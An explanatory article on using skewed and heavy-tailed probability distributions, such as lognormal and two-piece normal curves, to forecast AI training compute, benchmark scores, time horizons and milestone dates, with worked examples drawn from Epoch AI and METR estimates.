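# Probability distributions for skewed and heavy-tailed uncertainty in forecasts of AI compute and capability

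## What does it mean for a forecast to have uneven uncertainty?

A probability forecast attaches probabilities to the values that an unknown quantity might take. A plain "plus or minus" expresses the uncertainty well enough if the outcome could fall as far above the forecaster's best guess as below it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rarely have this symmetry. The computation behind the largest AI model of 2028 could be ten times the best guess, or 900% above it, but it cannot be more than 100% below it. A test score cannot exceed 100%. A milestone that has not yet been reached cannot have a date in the past, though it may never be reached.

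Statisticians describe this kind of lopsided uncertainty with probability distributions, which they group into families. Distributions in the same family share one formula and differ only in their parameters. The best-known family is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, which is a poor choice for many AI quantities.

### A small forecast of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that computers perform to train a model. It depends roughly on the model's size and the amount of data. The New York Times journalist Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, put it at 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On a chart with a linear axis, GPT-4's bar would be about 2% as tall as GPT-6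 Astra's, and GPT-1's would be invisible. Forecasters therefore usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

These totals are estimates, because the large companies do not publish the details of their training runs. They come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). When a developer reports nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's benchmark performance, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains. So forecasters of training compute are often predicting a number that outsiders will only ever know approximately.

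Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, with a range of 15 to 20 months across Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold annual growth. On this trend, 10²⁸ FLOP is a reasonable central guess for the training compute of the largest model released in the first half of 2028.

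Suppose a forecaster makes that guess and would not be surprised to miss by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, in either direction. A natural choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a positive quantity is normally distributed. Here the base-10 logarithm of the compute has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A normal distribution has about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, so this forecast puts about 68% probability on compute between 3.2 × 10²⁷ and 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 28 and the 0.5 are illustrative, but every other number about this forecast follows from them.

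### Reading the distribution

The familiar hump-shaped curve plots density, which is probability per unit of the horizontal axis. The probability that the outcome falls between two values is the area under the curve between them, not the height of the curve.

The cumulative distribution, F(x), is the probability that the outcome is x or less. For the example,

F(x) = Φ((log₁₀ x − 28) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, a function built into any spreadsheet. Running the formula backwards, from a probability to a value, gives a percentile (or quantile): the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. A normal curve has its 90th percentile 1.28 standard deviations above the centre. The logarithm's 90th percentile is therefore 28 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 28.64, and 10 to that power is 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The same step downwards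 gives a 10th percentile of 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A tail probability is the probability of an outcome beyond some extreme value. The value 10²⁹ FLOP is two standard deviations above the median, and the probability that a model exceeds it, 1 − F(10²⁹), is 2.3%.

| Percentile | Base-10 logarithm | Compute (FLOP) | Distance from the median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 26.84 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁷ below |
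| 10th | 27.36 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁷ below |
| 50th (median) | 28.00 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 0 |
| 90th | 28.64 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ above |
| 99th | 29.16 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ above |

"Best guess" is an ambiguous phrase, since a distribution has at least three candidates for its centre. The median is the 50th percentile. The mode is the peak of the density, often called the most likely value. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. On a symmetric bell curve the three coincide, but in FLOP the example's three centres are far apart. Write s for the standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15. Then

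mode = median × exp(−s²) = 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

mean = median × exp(s²/2) = 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The mean of this forecast is seven times its mode, so two people could appear to disagree badly if one reported the "expected" compute and the other the "most likely" compute. Neither number splits the outcomes evenly. The forecaster gives an 88% chance that the compute will exceed the mode and a 28% chance that it will exceed the mean. The median is the safest of the three to quote, partly because it marks the same outcome on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

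### Skew depends on the scale

A skewed distribution stretches further on one side of its centre than on the other. The example in the table is symmetric when measured in orders of magnitude, with the 10th and 90th percentiles each 0.64 from the median. It is skewed when measured in FLOP, where the 90th percentile is 4.4 times as far from the median as the 10th is.

That 4.4 is also the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median, and the two ratios are equal for every lognormal. If the 90th percentile is k times the median, the 10th is the median divided by k, so the distance from the median to the 90th percentile is (k − 1)/(1 − 1/k) = k times the distance from the median to the 10th. A more uncertain forecaster who uses a lognormal therefore produces a more lopsided forecast in FLOP, even if they have no opinion about which side is riskier.

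The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both columns. The logarithm of the 90th percentile is the 90th percentile of the logarithm, and the same holds for every other percentile, but densities change between the scales because the unit of width changes. The intervals from 5 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP and from 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP each span a factor of two and hold 22.6% of the probability. In FLOP, the upper interval is twice as wide, so the curve over it must be half as high on average. This stretching occurs along the whole axis, moving the peak to the left and creating a long tail to the right.

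A forecast can skew one way in ordinary units and the other way in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest training run in 2030 will cost $30 billion in a conservative scenario, $200 billion in a median one and $1 trillion in an aggressive one. In dollars, the range extends further above the median scenario ($800 billion) than below it ($170 billion). In orders of magnitude, it extends further below, because the conservative scenario is 6.7 times lower than the median and the aggressive one is only 5 times higher. Saying that "the risk is on the upside" would therefore be true of this forecast only in dollars. These are scenarios rather than percentiles, so they don't show the precise shape of the uncertainty.

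Some forecasts are still uneven on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a second forecaster gives a 10th percentile of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a median of 10²⁸ and a 90th percentile of 10²⁹. The 10th percentile is 0.52 orders of magnitude below the median, and the 90th is 1.0 above it. No lognormal passes through all three points, because a lognormal has only two parameters and is always symmetric on a logarithmic scale. This forecaster needs a family with a third parameter, such as a two-piece distribution, which joins two half-curves with different spreads at their common peak.

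### Skew, tail weight and bounds

Skew is a difference between the two sides of a distribution. It is easily confused with tail weight, which describes how quickly probability falls as outcomes get more extreme. A distribution can have heavy tails on both sides without any skew.

The first forecaster's lognormal gives a 2.3% probability of exceeding 10²⁹ FLOP and a 0.003% probability of exceeding 10³⁰, some 700 times smaller. If each further order of magnitude instead cut the probability only tenfold, the probability of exceeding 10³⁰ FLOP would be 0.23%. Statisticians call a tail heavy when it shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve, so that very extreme outcomes keep noticeable probability. A lognormal has a heavy upper tail when measured in FLOP, but the thin tails of a normal distribution when measured in orders of magnitude. Most compute forecasters think in orders of magnitude,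 so they may well find the lognormal's tail too thin.

Bounds are values that the outcome cannot go beyond. A lognormal distribution has a lower bound of zero. A normal distribution in FLOP has no lower bound, so one with the same mean and standard deviation as the example would put 27% of its probability on negative compute, which is meaningless. A bound often creates skew by compressing one side of the distribution, but a forecast of a test score centred on 50% can be symmetric between its lower and upper bounds.

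The wording of a question can also create a bound. The example is about the largest model released in the first half of 2028, which could in principle be smaller than today's largest. If the question were about the largest model released *up to* mid-2028, GPT-6 Astra would already count, and the answer could not be much below 10²⁷ FLOP. The lognormal would still put 2.3% of its probability below 10²⁷ FLOP. One remedy is truncation, which means cutting off the distribution at the bound and rescaling the rest to total 100%.

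### Compute, scores and dates

Most quantitative AI forecasts concern one of three kinds of target, each with different bounds. Training compute is always positive and has no fixed upper limit. Money, chips and electricity constrain it in practice, but nobody knows exactly how high it can go.

Compute is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This is one reason to forecast capability directly, usually as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Because scores run from 0 to 100%, uncertainty tends to extend further up when a forecast is centred near the bottom of the scale, at 10% for example, and further down when it is centred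 near the top. A forecast centred on 90% has only ten points of room above it and ninety below.

Some capability measures have no ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks into one open-ended score. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, a score of 156.2 with an error range from 153.7 to 159.7. The range extends 2.5 points below the score and 3.5 above it, so uncertainty can be slightly uneven even when measuring a model that already exists.

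When a forecast is for the date something first happens, the earliest possible date is today, but there may be no latest possible date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training runs will reach a full year in length around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, which leaves three years on the early side and seven on the late side. Date forecasts can also have even uncertainty, as in Epoch AI's estimate of 2027 for nine-month runs, with an interval from 2025 to 2029.

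Both intervals are conditional on current trends continuing, so they give no probability to a year-long run never happening. But Epoch AI also sees economic reasons why runs longer than about nine months would be a poor use of resources. If developers agree, they may never do a year-long run. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, the cumulative distribution levels off at 80%, so the forecast has a median date but no 90th percentile or mean.

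### Why a few per cent matter

Plans for safety, regulation and infrastructure often depend on outcomes that a forecaster rates at 1 to 10%, partly because a planner weighs a bad outcome by its probability times the loss it would cause. A forecast that is four percentage points too low distorts the expected loss more when the probability is small. If the forecast for a disaster is 50% and the true probability is 54%, the expected loss is 8% higher than the planner thought. If the forecast is 2% and the true probability is 6%, the expected loss is three times as high as the planner thought.

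The highest outcomes also account for much of the average. In the lognormal example, the top tenth of outcomes contributes 45% of the mean, and the top hundredth contributes 12%. If electricity demand rose in proportion to compute, nearly half of the expected demand would come from outcomes that the forecaster gives a combined one-in-ten chance.

Regulators face uneven uncertainty when they set compute thresholds in law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Anthropic once called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation and has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The number of models that such a rule will cover is very uncertain. Epoch AI projected 235 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in its median scenario, 61 in the conservative one and 528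 in the aggressive one. An agency that hires enough staff for 235 models will be seriously understaffed if the aggressive scenario occurs, even if that scenario was always unlikely.

Forecasters also say the least about the extremes. They typically give two to five percentiles rather than a whole curve. When Epoch AI polled 13 of its staff for that projection, it asked each of them for a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile. These answers leave 20% of the probability outside the stated range and don't indicate how far out it reaches. That depends on which distribution family is fitted to the percentiles. The first forecaster's 99th percentile of 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 2.3% chance of exceeding 10²⁹ FLOP both follow from choosing a lognormal. Another curve with the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles could fall off more slowly and put 4% above 10²⁹ FLOP.

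## Why is uncertainty about AI compute and capability uneven?

A few percentiles don't determine the shape of a forecast's tails, but knowing how the quantity arises can narrow the possibilities. For example, AI forecasts can involve multiplying uncertain numbers, which lengthens the upper tail, or taking the smallest of several uncertain numbers, which shortens it.

### Compute multiplies and compounds

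The compute used to train a model is a product of four numbers:

C = N × s × t × u,

where N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, t is the running time in seconds and u is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ran on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days and took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an analysis from August 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision Meta used. Perfect use of the chips would have given 10²⁶ FLOP, so the utilisation was about 40%.

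Suppose a forecaster could be wrong about each of the four numbers for a future run by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The compute will be 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, times the best guess if all four are high by that factor, and the best guess divided by 5.1 if all four are low by it. In FLOP, the high outcome is 410% above the best guess and the low one is 80% below it.

Independent errors partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors add. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 for each of the four numbers, it is a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 for their product, not 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. The sum of many independent errors also tends towards a normal distribution (the central limit theorem). This is the main theoretical argument for using the lognormal in compute forecasts, though it holds only approximately with four errors.

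Growth compounds the uncertainty. If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by 10ᵍ every year, then after T years

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + gT.

Log compute after T years is linear in g, the annual growth in orders of magnitude, so its distribution has the same shape as the distribution of g, stretched by a factor of T. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year, with an interval of fourfold to sixfold, which corresponds to a g of 0.70 with an interval of 0.60 to 0.78. Five years of growth at the low, central and high rates multiplies compute by 1,024, 3,125 and 7,776. The low result is 0.48 orders of magnitude below the central one, and the high result is 0.40 above it. The lower side of the interval is therefore 1.2 times as long as the upper side, and this ratio is the same for any number of years.

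That interval only covers uncertainty in estimating the past trend, and a forecaster also has to allow for the trend changing. Someone who finds a slowdown more plausible than a speed-up might give the annual growth factor a 10th percentile of 2, a median of 5 and a 90th percentile of 7. Over three years, these rates multiply compute by 8, 125 and 343. The 10th percentile is then 1.2 orders of magnitude below the median and the 90th only 0.4 above it, although in FLOP the 90th is still farther from the median.

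All of this assumes a single unknown growth rate that persists. If growth instead varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would offset each other, so the spread in log compute would grow with the square root of T and the skewness would shrink by the same factor. Over long periods, a forecaster can therefore mostly ignore the skew if they expect only year-to-year noise, but not if they worry about a lasting slowdown.

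Recent data give some reason to worry about a lasting slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, as of November 2026, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. If training compute is to keep growing fivefold a year, the difference has to come from sources that can't increase indefinitely: longer runs, runs spread over several sites, lower-precision arithmetic, better utilisation or a rising share of the world's chips.

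### Growth stops at the tightest limit

A training run can be no larger than its scarcest input allows. Write L₁, L₂ and so on for the largest runs that the supplies of power, chips, data and money would each permit. The largest feasible run is the minimum of these, and the minimum exceeds x only if every one of them exceeds x. If the limits are independent,

P(min > x) = P(L₁ > x) × P(L₂ > x) × P(L₃ > x) × …

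The product can never be greater than its smallest factor. It is much smaller far into the upper tail, where several factors are small at once.

In 2024, Epoch AI analysed whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, the trend at the time, through 2030. To estimate the available power, it projected that US data centre capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts (GW) to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW used for purposes other than AI and 30 GW left for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW. The range is wide partly because the power for AI is what remains after other uses. If total capacity were 10% higher, at 99 GW, and other uses still took 60 GW, the amount left for AI would be 30% higher.

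Epoch AI made similar estimates for chip production, training data and the "latency wall", a speed limit that exists because some training steps must happen one after another. The medians and probabilities in the table below are illustrative and come from assuming that each of Epoch AI's ranges is the middle 80% of a lognormal.

| Limit on a 2030 training run | Epoch AI's range (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Chance it allows 10³⁰ | Chance it allows 10³¹ |
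|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 19% | 1.5% |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7.1 × 10²⁹ | 41% | 4.1% |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 65% | 37% |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 98% | 66% |
| All four, if independent | | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 5% | 0.015% |

Power is the tightest limit, but including the other limits lowers the forecast further, especially at the top. The 90th percentile falls from 2 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.2, while the 10th percentile falls by a factor of only 1.6. The chance of exceeding 10³¹ FLOP falls by a factor of 100. On a log scale, the forecast for power alone is symmetric, but the combined forecast has a longer lower side, with its 10th percentile 0.92 orders of magnitude below the median and its 90th percentile 0.78 above.

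Treating the four limits as independent is a strong assumption. If they always moved together, the chance of exceeding 10³⁰ FLOP would be that of the tightest limit, 19% instead of 5%, and there would be no hundredfold reduction at 10³¹. Some positive correlation is likely, because an investment boom would pay for both power stations and chip factories, and a slump would reduce funding for both. Errors in the estimates are linked too, since Epoch AI assumed throughout that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can muster 10 to 40% of the distributed power or chips. If runs last longer, both limits are too low. The true answer probably lies between 5% and 19%, but the individual ranges aren't enough to determine where.

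Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint to limit them. Under the table's assumptions, the probability that all four limits would allow a run of that size is 32% if the limits are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. These probabilities conflict less with Epoch AI's conclusion than it seems, because Epoch AI described its supply estimates as conservative.

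Its later work has stayed close to this picture. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported another Epoch AI projection from that year, that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, and that power was more likely to be an obstacle than chips or capital. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, said exponential growth would likely continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for why growth might depart from this trend were investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

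The same limit shaped the investment scenarios behind Epoch AI's projection of how many models will exceed compute thresholds. Epoch AI added up the power that its median and aggressive scenarios implied for 2030, found the totals unreasonably high, and lowered the investment in both. In the final median scenario, investment in the largest cluster grows about threefold a year until 2030 and only 20% a year afterwards.

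Lead times further shorten the upper side of forecasts a few years ahead. Epoch AI's 2024 figures were about ten years for a transmission line, five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the US grid, and up to two years for delivery of a transformer. Solar and gas plants took less than two years to build. A company that decides today to train a much larger model in 2028 cannot get a new transmission line in time, but it can cancel an order immediately if it loses confidence.

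These limits matter more for later dates. At fivefold annual growth, compute would rise from nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over three years. A forecast for 2027 can therefore mostly follow the trend, but one for 2030 needs a shorter upper tail.

### A date is a distance divided by a speed

The unknown in many AI forecasts is the date on which progress crosses some threshold. If the threshold is a distance D away and progress moves at speed v, the waiting time is

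T = D / v.

Suppose the threshold is a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, three orders of magnitude beyond today's largest. The forecaster's best guess for the speed is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold annual growth. Uncertainty about the speed is symmetric and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.32 and 1.08, equally far from the best guess.

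The wait is 2.8 years at the fast speed, 4.3 at the middle speed and 9.5 at the slow speed. The fast case is therefore 1.5 years earlier than the middle one and the slow case 5.2 years later, even though the forecaster has no view on whether progress is more likely to be slower or faster than expected. Similarly, driving 20 km/h below an expected average of 50 km/h adds more time to a journey than driving 20 km/h above it saves.

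The late tail is also heavy. The wait exceeds t years if the speed is below D/t. Near zero speed, the probability of falling in a narrow band is roughly proportional to the width of the band, so for long waits

P(T > t) ≈ f(0) × D / t,

where f(0) is the density of the speed at zero. Doubling t only halves the probability. Tails of this kind never shrink fast enough for the average to settle: adding up P(T > t) over all future years gives the mean waiting time, and a sum of terms proportional to 1/t grows without limit. The forecast has a perfectly good median of 4.3 years and an infinite mean. In this example the normal distribution also puts 1% on speeds of zero or less, which mean "never", but the mean would be infinite even without that 1%.

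The probability of a very long wait depends on how the forecaster treats speeds near zero. If progress must be at least 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the wait cannot exceed 30 years and its mean is finite. If the speed has a lognormal distribution, the wait does too, with the same spread on a log scale and a finite mean. The three versions can agree closely on the 10th and 50th percentiles and still give very different probabilities of a 50-year wait.

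Published forecasts of dates often extend further after the median than before it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Eli Lifland's forecast for the arrival of an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers. Its 10th percentile is June 2027, its median is January 2030 and its 90th percentile is October 2070. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile is about 16 times as long as the gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

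### AI that speeds up AI research

In the division above, speed is an unknown constant. But if AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, progress speeds up further progress, which stretches the fast side of the distribution.

A simple model shows the effect. Measure progress x in units of one year's progress at today's speed, and let the speed be eʳˣ, so that each unit of progress raises it by roughly r (about 22% when r is 0.2). After t years, total progress is

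x = −ln(1 − rt) / r.

Over two years, r = 0 gives 2 units of progress, r = 0.2 gives 2.6 and r = 0.4 gives 4.0. A symmetric range for r of 0 to 0.4 therefore gives a skewed range for progress, which extends nearly three times as far above the result for r = 0.2 as below it. At r = 0.5 the formula gives infinite progress by the end of the second year. That is physically impossible, so some factor that the model leaves out must limit progress well before that point.

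The most direct evidence for such feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away.

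The interval around METR's estimate is uneven, extending 0.7 below and 1.0 above. It is almost even in ratio terms, since the estimate could be about 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. Outsiders can check only some of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

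The opposing argument is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose that a share f of research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI cannot hurry, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

If a fraction f of research time goes to work that can't be sped up, research as a whole can speed up by at most 1/f, a limit known as Amdahl's law. When f is 30%, making the rest ten times faster speeds up research 2.7 times, and making it infinitely faster speeds it up only 3.3 times. That ceiling rises to 5 if f is 20% but falls only to 2.5 if f is 40%, so even a forecaster who believes in the bottleneck should allow a wider range above their central estimate of the speedup than below it.

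Experiments compete with training and inference (running finished models) for chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each of the three used about a third of AI's power, and by May 2026 it saw demand for inference growing much faster than supply. Lifland and colleagues also lowered their probability of a very fast takeoff after adding to their model the training run that any software improvement needs before it takes effect.

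Some of the measured acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Three of the metrics that Epoch AI examined showed faster progress, but they were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have deliberately trained models to improve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length in Google's.

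A doubling of speed doesn't show which side is right. If f is 30%, AI would have to make the rest of research only 3.5 times faster to double the overall pace, so the ceiling could be anywhere from just above the present speed to far beyond it. There is enough evidence to lengthen the fast side of a capability forecast, but not enough to say by how much.

### Measurement has a long side too

Capability forecasts usually resolve on a measurement, and its error can be as skewed as the quantity itself. METR's time horizon is a well-documented example. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes.

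METR gives the agent a set of mostly software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), on a task of length t are

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵝ,

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take β = 1, and suppose that the longest tasks available take ten hours and a model solves 75% of them, give or take 15 percentage points. Success rates of 60%, 75% and 90% mean odds of 1.5, 3 and 9, so the horizon is 15, 30 or 90 hours. An even error in the success rate becomes an error of 15 hours on one side and 60 on the other. A model that solved every task would have no upper limit at all. Only tasks long enough for the model to fail can supply one.

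This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is 2.3 times below the estimate and the upper bound is 5.5 times above it. The interval is therefore lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, and no lognormal can match both the estimate and the interval. METR's task set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), so the part of the interval above 30 hours lies beyond anything METR had tested.

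Adding long tasks brings the upper bound closer to the estimate. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example, for short questions that the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail them all, cut the initial estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

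By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its updated set includes much longer tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

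A long upper side means that METR cannot rule out values far above its estimate, not that the true value is likely to be higher. Several known sources of bias may make the estimate too high. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizon by up to 35%, and that leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the human times also inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

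Corrections to time horizons can go in different directions. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widens the intervals by 14%.

Even if a model's time horizon were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in it would not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability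 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For a model near the bottom of the flat range, slightly underestimating its ability could lead to a large underestimate of its horizon, while an equally small overestimate would have much less effect.

The growth rate is less uncertain than the level. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend can thus treat an error in the starting level as a shift in dates. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon 5.5 times the estimate would bring every later milestone forward by about nine months, and one 2.3 times lower would delay it by about four.

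## How do two-piece and other skewed bell curves work?

A forecaster with reasons to make one side of a forecast wider than the other needs a skewed curve. The simplest is the two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another with a different spread. Its three parameters are the mode m, where the halves meet, and the spreads s₁ below the mode and s₂ above it. If s₂ is larger than s₁, the distribution skews upwards.

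### Making the halves meet

The two halves don't fit together without adjustment. A normal curve with half the spread of another is twice as tall, so there would be a step at the join. The two-piece normal removes the step by multiplying the left half by 2s₁/(s₁ + s₂) and the right half by 2s₂/(s₁ + s₂). The density is then

f(x) = A exp(−(x − m)² / 2s₁²) for x below m

f(x) = A exp(−(x − m)² / 2s₂²) for x above m,

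where A = √(2/π) / (s₁ + s₂) is the height at which the halves meet.

Each half of a normal curve has an area of one half. After the rescaling, the probability is s₁/(s₁ + s₂) below the mode and s₂/(s₁ + s₂) above it, so the wider side has more of the probability. A forecaster who widens the upper side to allow for surprises therefore also raises the chance that the outcome lands above the mode, whether or not they mean to.

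Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, gives the other formulas a forecaster needs:

mean = m + √(2/π) (s₂ − s₁)

variance = (1 − 2/π)(s₂ − s₁)² + s₁s₂.

Percentiles come from the ordinary normal curve, with the probability adjusted for the rescaling. Write Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p is less than the probability below the mode, the value with probability p below it is

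x = m + s₁ Φ⁻¹( p(s₁ + s₂) / 2s₁ ).

For larger p it is

x = m + s₂ Φ⁻¹( 1 − (1 − p)(s₁ + s₂) / 2s₂ ).

### A curve with several inventors

Francis Galton, the English statistician, proposed in 1896 to treat skewed data as two normal halves "pieced together at the mode". He called the method "extremely rude and scarcely defensible", though sometimes serviceable. Each half kept half of the probability because Galton did not rescale them, so they met at the median rather than the mode. Udny Yule, whose poverty figures Galton was using, replied that his own skewed curve was continuous around the mode and Galton's was not. With spreads of 0.5 and 1.0, the density of Galton's curve would drop from 0.80 to 0.40 at the join.

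Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, had already solved this problem, but he died in 1887 before finishing his book. Gottlob Friedrich Lipps completed it for publication in 1897. Under Fechner's "law of proportions", the spreads on the two sides of the mode are in the same ratio as the numbers of observations on each side, which is the condition for the two halves of the curve to meet.

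Francis Edgeworth reinvented the curve two years later and noted that it had no prior justification. There is still no theoretical reason to expect errors to follow a two-piece normal, whereas the central limit theorem gives a reason to expect a normal. Karl Pearson, who was promoting a rival family of curves, wrote in 1905 that the double curve "fails us hopelessly" and wrongly denied that Fechner had been first. According to Wallis, statisticians then largely forgot the curve until physicists reinvented it in 1973, a statistician in 1982 and meteorologists in 1990.

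### A worked compute forecast

In the earlier example of the largest training run of early 2028, a forecaster might think 10²⁸ FLOP is the most likely order of magnitude, with a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude below it and 1.0 above. Then m = 28, s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.0.

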